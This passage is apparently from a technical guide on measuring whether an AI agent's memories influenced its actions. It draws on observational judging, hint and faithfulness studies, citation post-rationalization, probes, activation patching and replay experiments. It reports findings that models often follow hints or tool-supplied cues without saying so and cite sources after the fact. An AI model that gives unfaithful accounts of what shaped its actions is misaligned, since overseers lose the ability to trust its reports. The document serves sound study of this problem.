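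Passing the task is weaker evidence than reproducing the token. In Singh's later experiment, an agent with no external memory still passed 21 of 180 tests, compared with 82 when it had a verbatim record of earlier events and 97 with one configuration of Mem0. The benchmark also tests other behavior, such as holding back when there is too little evidence, which an agent might do without remembering anything. An investigator should therefore search the output for the token.

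A copied token is also weak evidence about the rest of the decision. An agent that had already chosen serial tests could add the label because of an instruction in the note. The label would prove that text from the note reached the command, even though the note had no effect on the choice of serial tests. The tester could make the choice itself unguessable, for example by having the note name one of billions of possible test groups, but the experiment would then no longer test an ordinary choice between serial and parallel tests.

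In another part of their study, Al-Tawaha and colleagues plant unique fake credentials in an agent's configuration files. They then search for them in the agent's visible reply, the files it writes and the log of its tool calls, since an agent may leave a credential out of its reply but still write it to a file. Any credential they find must have come from the configuration files, but finding it doesn't show whether a remembered workflow led the agent to expose it.

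### Correlations and self-chosen reads

An investigator with records of many runs can look for patterns across them. One pattern is experience-following, in which an agent's output resembles a stored record more closely when its current task resembles the recorded task. The agent may be imitating the record, but similar tasks also call for similar solutions, so an agent that had never seen the record might produce much the same output. To tell these explanations apart, the investigator needs cases where the recorded solution is unusual or wrong for the new task.

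A correlation between how often agents recall memories and how well they perform also doesn't show by itself that the memories helped. Suppose agents playing a game complete more levels when they recall more memories per decision. The memories may help, but better players may also search more often, and agents that survive longer have more time to build up a store worth searching.

Trends over time can also mislead. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, an energy company then approaching collapse. The total number of unsafe responses rose as the assistant's memory grew, but it also rose for an assistant with no memory, because the emails themselves had become more sensitive. The assistants with memory produced more violations than the one without, but anyone who had seen only their records would have attributed too much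 of the increase to memory.

The problem is most serious when the agent decides whether to read its notes. In the following invented figures for 100 sessions, noticing a database setting in the test files makes the agent more likely both to search its notes and to run the tests serially. Searching always returns the note but doesn't affect the decision.

| What the agent noticed | Searched and read the note | Didn't search |
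|---|---|---|
| The database setting | 36 of 40 ran serially (90%) | 9 of 10 ran serially (90%) |
| Nothing relevant | 3 of 10 ran serially (30%) | 12 of 40 ran serially (30%) |
| All sessions | 39 of 50 ran serially (78%) | 21 of 50 ran serially (42%) |

Reading the note made no difference to the rate within each row, although in the totals the rate was 36 percentage points higher when the agent had read it. An investigator can correct for this only if the record includes what the agent had noticed, and an agent may favor serial tests without writing anything about them.

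MemGovern's cards may show the same kind of selection. The agent received ten short previews and then chose which cards to open. It acted on 15% of the full cards but on almost none of the previews. Full cards contain more to act on, but the agent had also picked those that seemed to fit its problem, usually after reproducing the bug. Some of the cards may have matched a diagnosis it was already forming.

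### Influence without a visible trace

A memory that appears unused in the record may still have influenced the agent. For example, a note that warns against parallel tests may stop the agent from running them, and the record won't show this if the agent never mentioned the idea. When a memory warns against a failure and the failure doesn't occur, MemUse doesn't count that as evidence that the memory helped. This rule keeps the judge from inventing successes, but it also means that a fully effective warning may get no credit.

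The influence of general advice is similarly hard to detect. The judge found TencentDB's block of working principles relevant in all 1,996 runs that received it, but found that the agent acted on it in only nine. The block may have had almost no effect. But such principles mostly recommend what a competent agent does anyway, and the rules require a specific detail as evidence of use. If the block made the agent slightly more careful throughout a run, MemUse would probably not detect the effect.

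Changes in task success leave the same uncertainty. In 71 runs, an agent with memory solved a task that all four runs without memory had failed, and in 64 of these the judge found no item that the agent had acted on. In another 87, the agent failed a task that all four had solved, and the judge found no such item in 80 of those. Chance could plausibly explain most of these reversals, since repeated runs without memory also differed from one another on many tasks. But the judge can't detect an effect that left no trace, so Xu and colleagues define "none" as a failure to establish use, not as proof of no effect.

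The study's verdicts describe behaviour in the recorded run, "not a counterfactual effect on task success". But observation works on natural runs, including those that nobody can repeat because the model or the files have since changed. It also needs fewer model calls when there are many memories. The judge needed about 77,000 calls for the whole study, while testing each of the 172,194 items separately, with only ten calls that include it and ten that don't, would take about 3.4 million.

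Observing runs is therefore a good way to choose which memories to test experimentally. Two cards accounted for seven of MemGovern's ten harmful items, and the judge found harm every time the agent acted on either card. One card summarised a rejected proposal to remove an optimisation from Django, a web framework. The accepted repair kept the optimisation and corrected it. The judge found that this card had misled the agent in all four runs of the same task. The repetition makes a coincidence less likely, and the card's content suggests how it could do harm, but an agent without the card might also have tried to remove the optimisation.

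## The model's own explanation and its internal activity

Some records contain the model's own reason for its choice. Suppose the response to call 9 in the invented log has this sentence just before the command: "My notes say these tests share a database, so I'll run them one at a time." This sentence doesn't prove that the note led to the serial run, because a model generates an explanation the same way it generates a command, by continuing the text it has so far. With the note in the input and a serial run about to follow, a sentence linking the two is a likely continuation, even if the model would have proposed the serial run without the note.

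An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) applies this definition to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Researchers can't easily interpret the process itself, so they usually look for inconsistent behaviour. For example, adding a hint may change the model's answer even though its reasoning never mentions the hint.

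### Hint experiments

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning didn't mention the features.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested how often two models trained to reason at length acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete.

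Young repeated the experiment on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If the answer has changed to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, a language model judge decides whether the reasoning acknowledges that it relied on the hint.

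The hints influenced 10,276 of 35,856 answers, and the judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. These rates therefore can't be treated as fixed properties of a model and applied to another agent.

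One hint resembles a memory because it states that the model chose a particular option when it answered the same question in a previous conversation. This hint changed relatively few answers (650), and the judge found that the model acknowledged it in only 35.5% of those cases, the lowest rate among the five hints assessed. The hint was false and named an answer, so the rate might differ for a true note about a database.

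The rate also depends on how the reasoning is judged. A second method counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models. It found acknowledgements in 68.6% of the same 650 cases. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human labels.

The third step compares only one answer given with the hint to one given without it. A model that changes its answer for an unrelated reason will sometimes choose the hinted option, and its reasoning then correctly omits the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. Without a list of options, a model is unlikely to arrive at one particular wrong answer by chance.

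An investigator also has to check the model's reasoning text, because the final answer may leave out a hint that the reasoning mentions. In a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who kept only the final messages of an agent built on that model would have concluded that it never acknowledged a hint.

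### Cues that arrive through a tool

Most hint experiments put the hint in the user's message, but an agent that searches its notes receives them as the result of a tool call. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two placements using identical text. In one scenario, a model answers a question about a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and the input also reveals the user's political views through material such as personal notes, emails or a short profile.

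Gema and colleagues distinguish mentioning a cue from stating a decision to act on it. For the test note, "The notes mention a shared database" is a mention, while "I'll run the tests serially because of the notes" states a decision. All 15 open models they tested stated such decisions less often when the cue came from a tool, by 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another. The models also stated decisions less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when they received a summary.

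Gema and colleagues measure how often a model silently follows the preference by multiplying the share of answers that follow it by the share of those answers whose reasoning contains no stated decision to follow it. For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those contain no such statement, 20% of all answers follow it silently. This figure was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results, depending on the model.

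Some of these answers might have matched the preference without being influenced by it. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model already took a firm position without the cue, but the model can also take a position by chance when it answers again. The comparison between the two placements is more informative than the absolute number of silent cases.

A developer might tell the agent to cite its notes, but a similar instruction had mixed results when Gema and colleagues tested it. They told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The instruction narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent cases became more common for user messages, which is not an improvement in disclosure.

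### Citations that support an answer without having produced it

An explanation can also name a memory that had no effect. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) discusses this problem for systems that retrieve documents and cite them. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful only if the document was also retrieved and causally affected the statement. If the agent learned about the shared database from a README file and then cited item 17, the citation would be correct but not faithful.

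In post-rationalization, a model gets its answer from what it learned in training and then finds a document to cite for it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training and cite whichever retrieved page agrees. The output is the same as if the model had taken the answer from the page, so reading it more closely won't show where the answer came from.

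Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and asked the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered document for that phrase. A stray phrase gives no real support, so they treated such a citation as a sign that the model was matching words.

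When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the researchers had picked the document at random, 57% if the document was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

The experiment by Wallat and colleagues shows that a model can cite a document for words that have no useful context there. They summarise the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) extends that figure to current retrieval systems in general. The experiment supports neither statement, because the 57% is the share of altered documents that one model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. The added phrase may also have affected the new answer, in which case the citation wasn't purely after the fact.

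Training a model to search well doesn't appear to reduce post-rationalization. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three search agents with the models they were trained from. The agents' training rewarded correct final answers and, for one agent, good search steps, but not citing the passage that had produced the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the rate of post-rationalization changed by between −1.2 and +0.7 percentage points. The uncertainty intervals all included zero, but they were wide enough to allow a change of several points.

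*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's stated plan or reason for using a tool may also be a plausible justification that didn't determine the outcome.

The invented figures below show why you can't measure a note's influence by how often an agent credits it. Each row describes many repeated runs by a different agent.

| Agent | Serial with the note | Serial without it | Influence | Runs that credit the note |
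|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 0.55 | 80% |
| B | 95% | 40% | 0.55 | 5% |
| C | 95% | 94% | 0.01 | 80% |
| D | 95% | 94% | 0.01 | 5% |

The note usually influences agent B's decision without appearing in B's explanation. Agent C's explanation usually cites the note, even though the note has almost no effect on C's decision. An investigator would need runs without the note to tell agents A and C apart.

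### Should explicit credit count as use?

MemUse counts a memory as used when the agent explicitly credits it for an action, even without other evidence. There is a good case for this rule because the credit identifies a particular memory, which matters when several contain similar advice, and a judge can check the credit against the record. If the credit comes before the command, it also becomes part of the text from which the model generates that command.

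Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, provide evidence that a model's written reasoning affects its actions. Their agent must archive unlocked log files in a small file system and leave locked ones alone. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, let the model write its reasoning for each, and then swapped the reasoning between the two. The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in none of the 114 pairs when given its original reasoning, but in 43 when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version.

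But editing only the statements about the lock, and leaving the rest of the reasoning as it was, changed the model's decision to move the file in just one pair. The command appears to have depended more on the plan and conclusion than on the stated fact. Similarly, if someone removed "My notes say these tests share a database" from the agent's reasoning but left "I'll run them one at a time", the command might well stay the same. The experiment also starts from finished reasoning, so it can't show whether a memory produced that reasoning.

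MemUse's rule accepts an agent's statement in place of evidence for the causal link that the investigator wants to establish. An agent that had already read the instruction in the README can still write "as my notes say", and the rule would count the note as used. The rule can also distort comparisons between agents, because a model that explains itself more freely will appear to use its memories more. Such statements do meet a definition of use based on visible signs, but an investigator should report them separately from actions that contain information only the memory supplied.

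If the agent credits the note only in its closing message to the developer, that statement can't have affected a command it had already proposed. By then the model has both the note and the command in its input, so it could connect them even if something else caused the command.

### Attention and probes

An investigator with access to a model's internal activity doesn't have to rely on what the model writes. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the model computes from the activations in the previous layer. A mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and attention weights measure how strongly each token draws on those before it.

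High attention to the note's tokens is only correlational evidence. A model needs to attend to the note to write "my notes say so", even if it had already chosen a serial run. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that attention weights can't reveal post-rationalization in citations, because a model that looks for support after choosing its answer will also attend to the supporting passage.

Low attention to the note doesn't prove that it had no effect, either. When Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B whether a file was locked, the information that determined its answer was mainly at the token stating the fact in early layers, at the question's tokens by the middle layers, and then at the last token. Checking only whether the last token attended to the original statement in a late layer could therefore miss the statement's influence.

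A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict when an agent needs its memory. They collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 runs, and a language model labelled the points at which the agent should compress its history or recall something no longer in its input. The probes took as input the final activation of Qwen3.5-9B just before the next action.

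The controls test whether a classifier could make the same predictions from something simpler than the model's internal activity. Each score below is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information given to the classifier | Need to compress | Need to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Input length and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
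| Length, turns and the last type of tool | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Word frequencies in the recent text | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Numerical summary (embedding) of the recent text | 0.546 | 0.594 |
| Activation after reading the whole context | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| Activation after reading only the task and recent text | 0.776 | 0.761 |

The controls weaken the result for the compression probe, because most of its success could come from detecting that the input is long. The result for recall is stronger, because length and turn count predict recall barely better than chance. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the text-based controls received much less of the history than the main probe. But the recall probe did almost as well on the shorter context, so the extra history probably doesn't explain its advantage over those controls.

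Wang and colleagues describe their claims as "predictive rather than causal". Their labels are another model's assessments of what the agent needs just before it receives a memory. For the test note, a high score would suggest that this was a sensible time to search for it, but would not show what effect reading it had.

Mouseli and Moayedi found a clear case of an accurate probe relying on a direction that had little effect on the model's answer. Their probe used late activations to classify a file as locked or unlocked, almost without error. Changing the activations only along the probe's direction reproduced at most 2% of the lock's effect on the answer. Changing them along another direction, calculated from the average difference between matched pairs of prompts, reproduced nearly all the effect of changing the whole activation at that token.

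### Patching activations

That last experiment used activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Patching is an intervention, unlike examining attention weights or using probes. Mouseli and Moayedi also used it to compare what determines a model's action with what determines its answer to a question about the relevant fact.

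They began with pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a particular log file was initially locked. They followed each prompt with either a question about whether the file was locked or a cue for the next command, with no written reasoning in between. Their earlier patching experiments had used different pairs for the question and the command and placed the question later in the conversation. Here, the question and the command used the same pairs and followed identical text, so those differences couldn't explain the result.

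They ran the model on the unlocked version but replaced the activations at one layer, for one group of tokens, with those from the locked version. For each output they calculated the recovered fraction:

R = (patched − unlocked) / (locked − unlocked).

For the action, each of the three terms is the log-probability of the command to move the file, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model produces it. If this value were, for example, −2 in the unlocked run, −10 in the locked run and −6 after patching, R would be (−6 + 2) / (−10 + 2), or 0.5, and the copied activations would account for half of the difference between the unlocked and locked runs.

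In Qwen3-8B, patching the history after the statement about the lock recovered up to 0.57 of the difference in the action, but at most 0.19 of the difference in the answer to the question. The answer depended mostly on the tokens of the question itself, and patching those recovered up to 0.72 of the difference. Similarly, in Qwen3.5-9B, patching the history recovered 0.39 of the difference in the action and at most 0.06 of the difference in the answer.

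If an investigator asks an agent after a run whether the integration tests share a database, a correct answer shows that the model can retrieve the fact when asked. The fact may still not have affected the test command the agent ran, because the answer and the command can depend on activity in different places in the model.

A strong effect doesn't mean the model used the right information, either. In another set of pairs, a background event had reversed the lock after the initial statement. Mouseli and Moayedi analysed the 53 pairs in which Qwen3-8B's answer and action both followed the outdated value. Patching the rest of the history recovered 0.81 of the difference in the action, but the action depended on a fact that was no longer true.

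The recovered fractions need not add up to one, because Mouseli and Moayedi patched each group of tokens separately. The fractions are also limited because one output is a choice between two words and the other is a command of three tokens. The researchers kept only pairs in which the lock had a noticeable effect on both outputs, so R can't be used to estimate how often the lock matters.

### What internal access adds to a rerun

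R is a share of a difference, so it can be large even when the difference is small. In a related set of 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B's most probable command without reasoning moved the file in 18 cases when the file was unlocked and 4 when it was locked. The lock changed few commands, even though patching could trace a large part of the lock's effect on command probabilities. To find out how much a memory matters, an investigator still has to rerun the decision with and without it.

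Rerunning a model without the memory can be enough by itself. In one of Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments, an agent had a note from an earlier reply that a file was unlocked, but a later event locked it. When acting without writing new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes in the input and in 10 of 75 without them. That is good evidence that outdated notes influenced its actions, and it required no access to activations.

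If reruns had established that the test note makes a serial command more likely, patching the model's internal activity could help show whether the note's tokens affected the command directly or through a plan that the agent wrote after reading the note. Patching could also test whether the sentence "my notes say so" and the command depend on the same activity. Mouseli and Moayedi's comparison of answers and actions suggests how to do this, although they didn't test a stated reason for using a memory.

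Most commercial models run on their provider's servers and return only text, sometimes with the probabilities of individual tokens, so customers can't read or replace the activations. Wang and colleagues' memory controller avoids this problem by taking its activations from a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B while another model chooses the actions. These activations can be useful for deciding when to compress a history, but they aren't evidence of what happened inside the model that proposed the test command.

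## Rerunning a decision without the memory

To find out how the note affected the choice of test command, an investigator can rerun the model on the recorded input with the note removed. Rerunning a model on a recorded input, either unchanged or with one stated change, is called a replay. Because outputs are sampled and can vary between runs, the investigator has to run many replays with the note and many without it.

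### The basic experiment

For the invented log, the procedure has five steps:

1. Find the first input that contained the read result. This is the input of call 8, where the note arrived in message 12.
2. Make two versions of that input, an exact copy and a copy without the note, and keep everything else identical.
3. Write down the scoring rule before running anything.
4. Start the agent 40 times from each version, alternating between them, and let it continue until it proposes a test command.
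5. Score the proposals without knowing which version each came from, and compare the two shares.

The agent has to continue past call 8 because its original response to that call only edited the rounding function. Each run needs a fresh copy of the repository, or one run's edits will affect the next.

Suppose the agent proposes the serial command in 31 of the 40 runs with the note and in 12 of the 40 without it. These figures are invented, like all the figures for this example. The estimated influence is

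31/40 − 12/40 = 0.775 − 0.300 = 0.475,

or 47.5 percentage points. The note made the serial command much more likely in this situation, although the agent chose it in almost a third of the runs without the note. Forty runs per version also leave some room for chance.

The original run doesn't belong among the 31, because the investigator chose it for having run the tests serially and including it would bias the count. The exact copies also help check whether the record is complete. If the agent almost never proposes the serial command from them, either the original proposal was a rare draw or the record lacks something that the model received.

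The scoring rule has to cover ambiguous cases, such as a plain command that runs serially by default, or a run in which the agent never proposes a test. If six of the runs without the note end with no test command and the investigator drops them, 12 of 40 becomes 12 of 34, and the difference falls from 47.5 to 42.2 points. Both rules are defensible, but an investigator who chooses after seeing the results can pick the more striking number. Dropping runs is also risky because the note may affect whether the agent tests at all.

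The runs should use the agent's normal temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable next token, so repeated runs are nearly identical. If the note raised the probability of the serial command from 0.55 to 0.95, the agent might propose that command every time with or without the note, and the investigator would see no effect. A smaller rise, from 0.45 to 0.55, could make the agent appear to switch from never proposing the command to always proposing it.

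### What replaces the note

An investigator can rerun the decision without the note in several ways. The agent asked for a search and received a result, so the investigator must decide what the input should contain in place of that exchange. The invented results below show how much this choice could matter.

| What the model receives | When this would happen in practice | Serial proposals | Difference from 31 of 40 |
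|---|---|---|---|
| The search result with the note's 63 characters deleted | The memory system returned a heading with nothing under it | 12 of 40 | 47.5 points |
| The search result "No records found" | Nobody had ever stored a note about these tests | 8 of 40 | 57.5 points |
| Neither the search request nor a result | The agent never consulted its memory | 16 of 40 | 37.5 points |

An empty result can itself affect the decision, because an agent that reads "No records found" may conclude that nobody has had trouble with the integration tests. The parallel command would then look safer, and some of the 57.5 points would come from the empty result rather than the note.

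What to replace the retrieved note with depends on the claim being tested. To find out what would have happened if nobody had written the note, the investigator can replace it with "No records found", provided that the search would have returned nothing else. In a fuller store, another item would have taken the note's place. To find out whether consulting the memory mattered, the investigator should compare the original run with one in which the agent didn't search.

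That last comparison is hard to set up. Deleting only the result leaves a tool call with no result, an abnormal input that some model services reject. A model that does receive it may repeat the search or treat its memory as broken. Deleting the request as well returns the input to its state before call 7, where the agent will often repeat the same search. The investigator can prevent this by withdrawing the search tool, but that changes the list of tools the model receives.

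A repeated search can also spoil the other comparisons. Any agent that continues past call 8 may search again, so the store used in the runs without the note must not contain item 17. All three alternatives remove both the note's content and its presence, so separating the effects of the two requires a neutral replacement or a swap.

### Copies that survive a late removal

Removing the note only from the input to call 9, where the agent proposed the command, can understate the note's influence, because the note may also have affected earlier responses that remain in that input. Suppose the response to call 8 had ended with the sentence "I'll run the integration tests one at a time once this is fixed." That sentence would stay in the input to call 9 after the note was deleted from message 12. The agent might then propose the serial command in 29 of 40 runs without the note and 31 of 40 with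 it. An investigator who saw only this difference of 5 percentage points would conclude that the note hardly mattered, even if the note had led the agent to write the sentence.

Mouseli and Moayedi found this kind of persistence in their experiment on locked files. Editing only the statements about the lock in the model's reasoning almost never changed its action.

Deleting the agent's sentence along with the note doesn't solve the problem, because the deletion might remove a plan the agent would have written without the note. Starting from call 8 avoids guessing, because the agent writes its own plan in every run, whether or not the note is present.

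Removing the note late measures only how much the decision still depended on the note's presence after the agent had written everything that followed it. An investigator who intends to measure this should say so and report the result separately.

The agent may also have copied the advice outside the conversation, into a to-do file, a code comment or a new memory item. Restoring the files and the memory store to their state just before the note arrived removes these copies without anyone having to find them.

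### What has to stay the same

The difference between the two versions measures the note's influence only if nothing else differs between them. The investigator has to control at least the following:

- the model version and its settings, including temperature, the limit on output length and the amount of reasoning
- the standing instructions and the descriptions of the tools
- the other memories in the input, and those that a later search could return
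- the repository, the date and anything else that the tools can read
- any reasoning from earlier calls that the service passes back to the model

A customer of a hosted model can't always rerun a decision under the same conditions. The provider may put a newer model behind the same name, retire the old one, or not let customers set the temperature. It may also add instructions that the customer never sees.

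Hidden reasoning is the hardest item on the list to handle. Some services keep a model's reasoning on their own servers, or return it in encrypted form, and supply it to the model again on the next call. If the investigator can't restore the reasoning from calls 1 to 7, neither version reproduces the original situation exactly, though the two may still be comparable. Starting from call 9 is worse, because the hidden reasoning from call 8 may restate the note, and the investigator can't read or remove it.

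The procedure alternates between runs with the note and runs without it so that anything that can't be held fixed varies in the same way for both. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the update affects both sets of runs about equally. Comparing new runs without the note to old logs with it lacks this protection, because an update made since the old logs would affect only the new runs. If the model has been updated, the result describes the current service, which may behave differently from the model that made the original decision.

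An agent that stores notes during one run may read them in the next, so the experiment must also avoid altering the memory it tests. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built an assistant's memory from the first part of a stream of messages, then tested requests against a read-only copy. They repeated the same 40 requests each time the memory had grown by another 200 messages. Changes in the results from one copy to the next therefore couldn't come from harder requests or from memories of earlier tests.

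### Experiments that compare answers with and without memory

Several studies compare a response given with memory to one given without it. Yuan and colleagues made this comparison for 1,540 questions about long conversations. GPT-5 mini answered each question once with five retrieved memories and once with none, and a language model judge compared both answers with the correct one. The judge classed the memories as beneficial if the answer given with them was better, harmful if it was worse, ignored if it was the same, and neutral if it differed but was equally correct.

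The share of beneficial cases ranged from 46.2% to 79.0%, and the share of ignored cases from 6.6% to 29.2%, depending on how the system stored and retrieved memories. In the configuration with the highest share of ignored cases, only 10.6% of the retrieved entries were relevant, or about one relevant entry for every two questions. The model therefore often had nothing to use, which makes "ignored" a misleading name for many of these cases.

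The large benefits are convincing because the model could hardly have guessed facts from a private conversation. The design would work less well for the test command, because the prompt without memories is also worded differently. A coding agent told that it has no access to earlier notes might become more cautious and run the tests serially for that reason. Removing all five memories at once also can't show which ones mattered.

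*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) kept the instructions the same in both conditions. Its system decides whether a chatbot should store a candidate memory by testing how the memory would affect future responses. In the paper's example, a user asks for a restaurant that suits a vegetarian colleague. If a system wrongly stores "user is strictly vegetarian", the chatbot objects weeks later when the user asks for a steakhouse.

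For each candidate memory, a language model writes three future requests. The memory should help with the first, make no difference to the second, and be inappropriate for the third because something has changed. For the test note, these could be requests to test the checkout code, to rename a button, and to run the tests now that each has its own database. The chatbot answers each request once with the memory and once without it. One judge chooses the better response without seeing the memory or knowing which response used it. A second model, the auditor, sees everything and decides whether the memory changed the response. The system converts these verdicts into points for each request and averages the points. It stores the memory if the average is positive and rejects it if the average is negative. Another judge decides ties.

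ConMem's decisions about whether to store a memory matched those of human users in 75.2% of 1,079 cases. Storing every candidate memory would have matched in 72.2%, but it would have kept all the memories that users didn't want. ConMem rejected 39% of those. When Zhang and colleagues removed the auditor and relied on which response was better, agreement fell to 55.1%. One likely reason is that two responses to the same request differ in quality even when the memory has no effect, and the system has only one response with the memory and one without it.

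The auditor compensates for this by reading the two responses and judging what caused the difference. Doing so has the same weakness as judging influence from a record, because a plausible connection may be a coincidence. Repeated sampling would provide direct evidence but require more model calls. ConMem already makes 14 per memory, six of them to generate responses, and sampling ten responses of each kind would raise those six to 60.

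Single pairs cause a similar problem in the study by Al-Tawaha and colleagues. They attribute a violation to memory only if the paired response without memory is safe and the unsafe content matches a retrieved passage. Suppose an assistant answers a request unsafely 20% of the time whether or not it has a memory. Only the response with memory will be unsafe in 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of pairs. The matching requirement would exclude some of these pairs, but probably not all. An investigator could estimate the contribution of chance by also counting pairs in which only the response without memory was unsafe.

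Judging errors can also create a difference. In one pair, the assistant promised the same unauthorised waiver with and without memory, but the judge flagged only the response with memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that the rate of violations rose as the memory grew, reaching about 30 to 50% for some systems on synthetic messages. Chance and judging errors probably inflate those rates, but they don't readily explain the rise, since the requests stayed the same.

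The study is inconsistent about whether the comparison is required. In the main text, a violation counts as memory-induced only if the assistant responds safely without the memory, but an appendix describes the same check as optional, for use when there is enough computing power. Without the check, the label would depend only on matching passages, and unsafe behavior that would have happened anyway could be counted as harm from memory.

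### Separating the text from the search

A replay from call 8 keeps the agent's search in both versions, so it measures the effect of the text the search returned, not of anything the agent worked out while deciding what to search for.

Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentIdeaBench*, separated these two effects in a study of scientific ideas. The material came from published papers and not from an agent's memory, but the same design would work for stored notes. Language models proposed a research hypothesis for a narrow field of science under different conditions:

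- **Static:** the model received the titles and abstracts of papers that the researchers had chosen.
- **Active:** the model received only the name of the field and could make up to ten calls to search for and open papers.
- **Replay:** the model received up to ten of the papers that it had found in its own active run, in the same format as in the static condition.

Three language models, two of which were also being tested, scored the hypotheses from 1 to 10. Across 28 models and ten fields, the average score was 4.72 for static, 4.80 for replay and 5.06 for active. Giving models the papers they had found themselves, instead of the researchers' selection, added 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. Letting them do the search added another 0.26.

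The papers supplied to the models seem to have made little difference to the score on this task. The replay condition makes it unlikely that better papers caused the gain, and so does a fourth condition, in which models received no papers and scored 4.82. Someone who compared only the active and static conditions might have credited the gain to better papers.

However, the replay didn't keep the text exactly the same. It included only the first ten papers from the search results, and an agent that searched several times may have read more. The active condition also gave the model several turns, and Mo and colleagues don't separate the benefit of those turns from the benefit of choosing what to read. The 0.26-point difference therefore reflects the effect of the whole search process.

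An investigator could apply the same design to the test note by giving it to new agents at the start of the session, without having them search for it. If these agents chose the serial command much less often than agents that had searched for the note, the search would account for part of what looked like the note's influence. For example, an agent that searches for "shared database" may already have read the database settings.

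### Switching a whole memory system on or off

Developers often evaluate memory by comparing an agent that has a memory system with one that has a simpler system or none. For the coding agent, switching the system off would remove item 17, but also every other note, the search tool and the instructions for using it. A better result with the system on could come from any of these, so it doesn't show that the test note influenced a decision.

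*MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) shows how one component can account for a memory system's apparent advantage. Mem0 answered 72.7% of 88 questions about past conversations correctly, compared with 61.4% for a simple system that stored the conversations word for word and retrieved passages from them. The 11-point gap seemed to come from Mem0 extracting facts before storing them.

Wang then changed only the simple system's embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. The simple system then answered 65 of the 88 questions correctly (73.9%), and Mem0 answered 64 (72.7%). Wang describes this as a reversal, but with a difference of one question, it is safer to conclude that Mem0's lead disappeared. The two systems' embedding models still weren't identical, and the 88 questions covered only two of the benchmark's six question types.

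The larger test is stronger evidence that the embedding model matters. On all 500 questions, the same change raised the simple system's accuracy from 47.2% to 53.4%. Individual cases show why. When the system was asked how long a user's commute was, it retrieved a passage that mentioned an hour with the first embedding model, and the passage with the correct answer, 45 minutes, with the second. The same model wrote the answer both times, but it received different text.

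Wang also gave the model randomly chosen passages, and it answered 3.2% of questions correctly, compared with 2.2% with no memory. This control shows that the gain from retrieval depended on relevant text. The same control matters even more in tests of a coding agent, because the agent can choose the serial command without help, and any extra text might change how often it does.

Systems can also differ in how much of the history they can access. Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, found this problem in an earlier version of the same evaluation, where some methods could search the whole history and others had already discarded most of it. The new version separates what a system keeps from what it selects when a question arrives. In each of 300 episodes, the system receives ten facts and then two questions, and it can pass three facts to the model. The figures below show how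 often those three included the one needed.

| Facts selected for the model | System keeps the last five facts | System keeps all ten facts |
|---|---|---|
| The three most recent | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| The three closest to the question | 46.8% | 100.0% |

The best cell beats the worst by 68.7 points, but the two systems differ both in whether they select facts by the question and in how much they keep. When both keep only five facts, selecting by the question adds 15.5 points. Huang attributes the other 53.2 to access to the full history.

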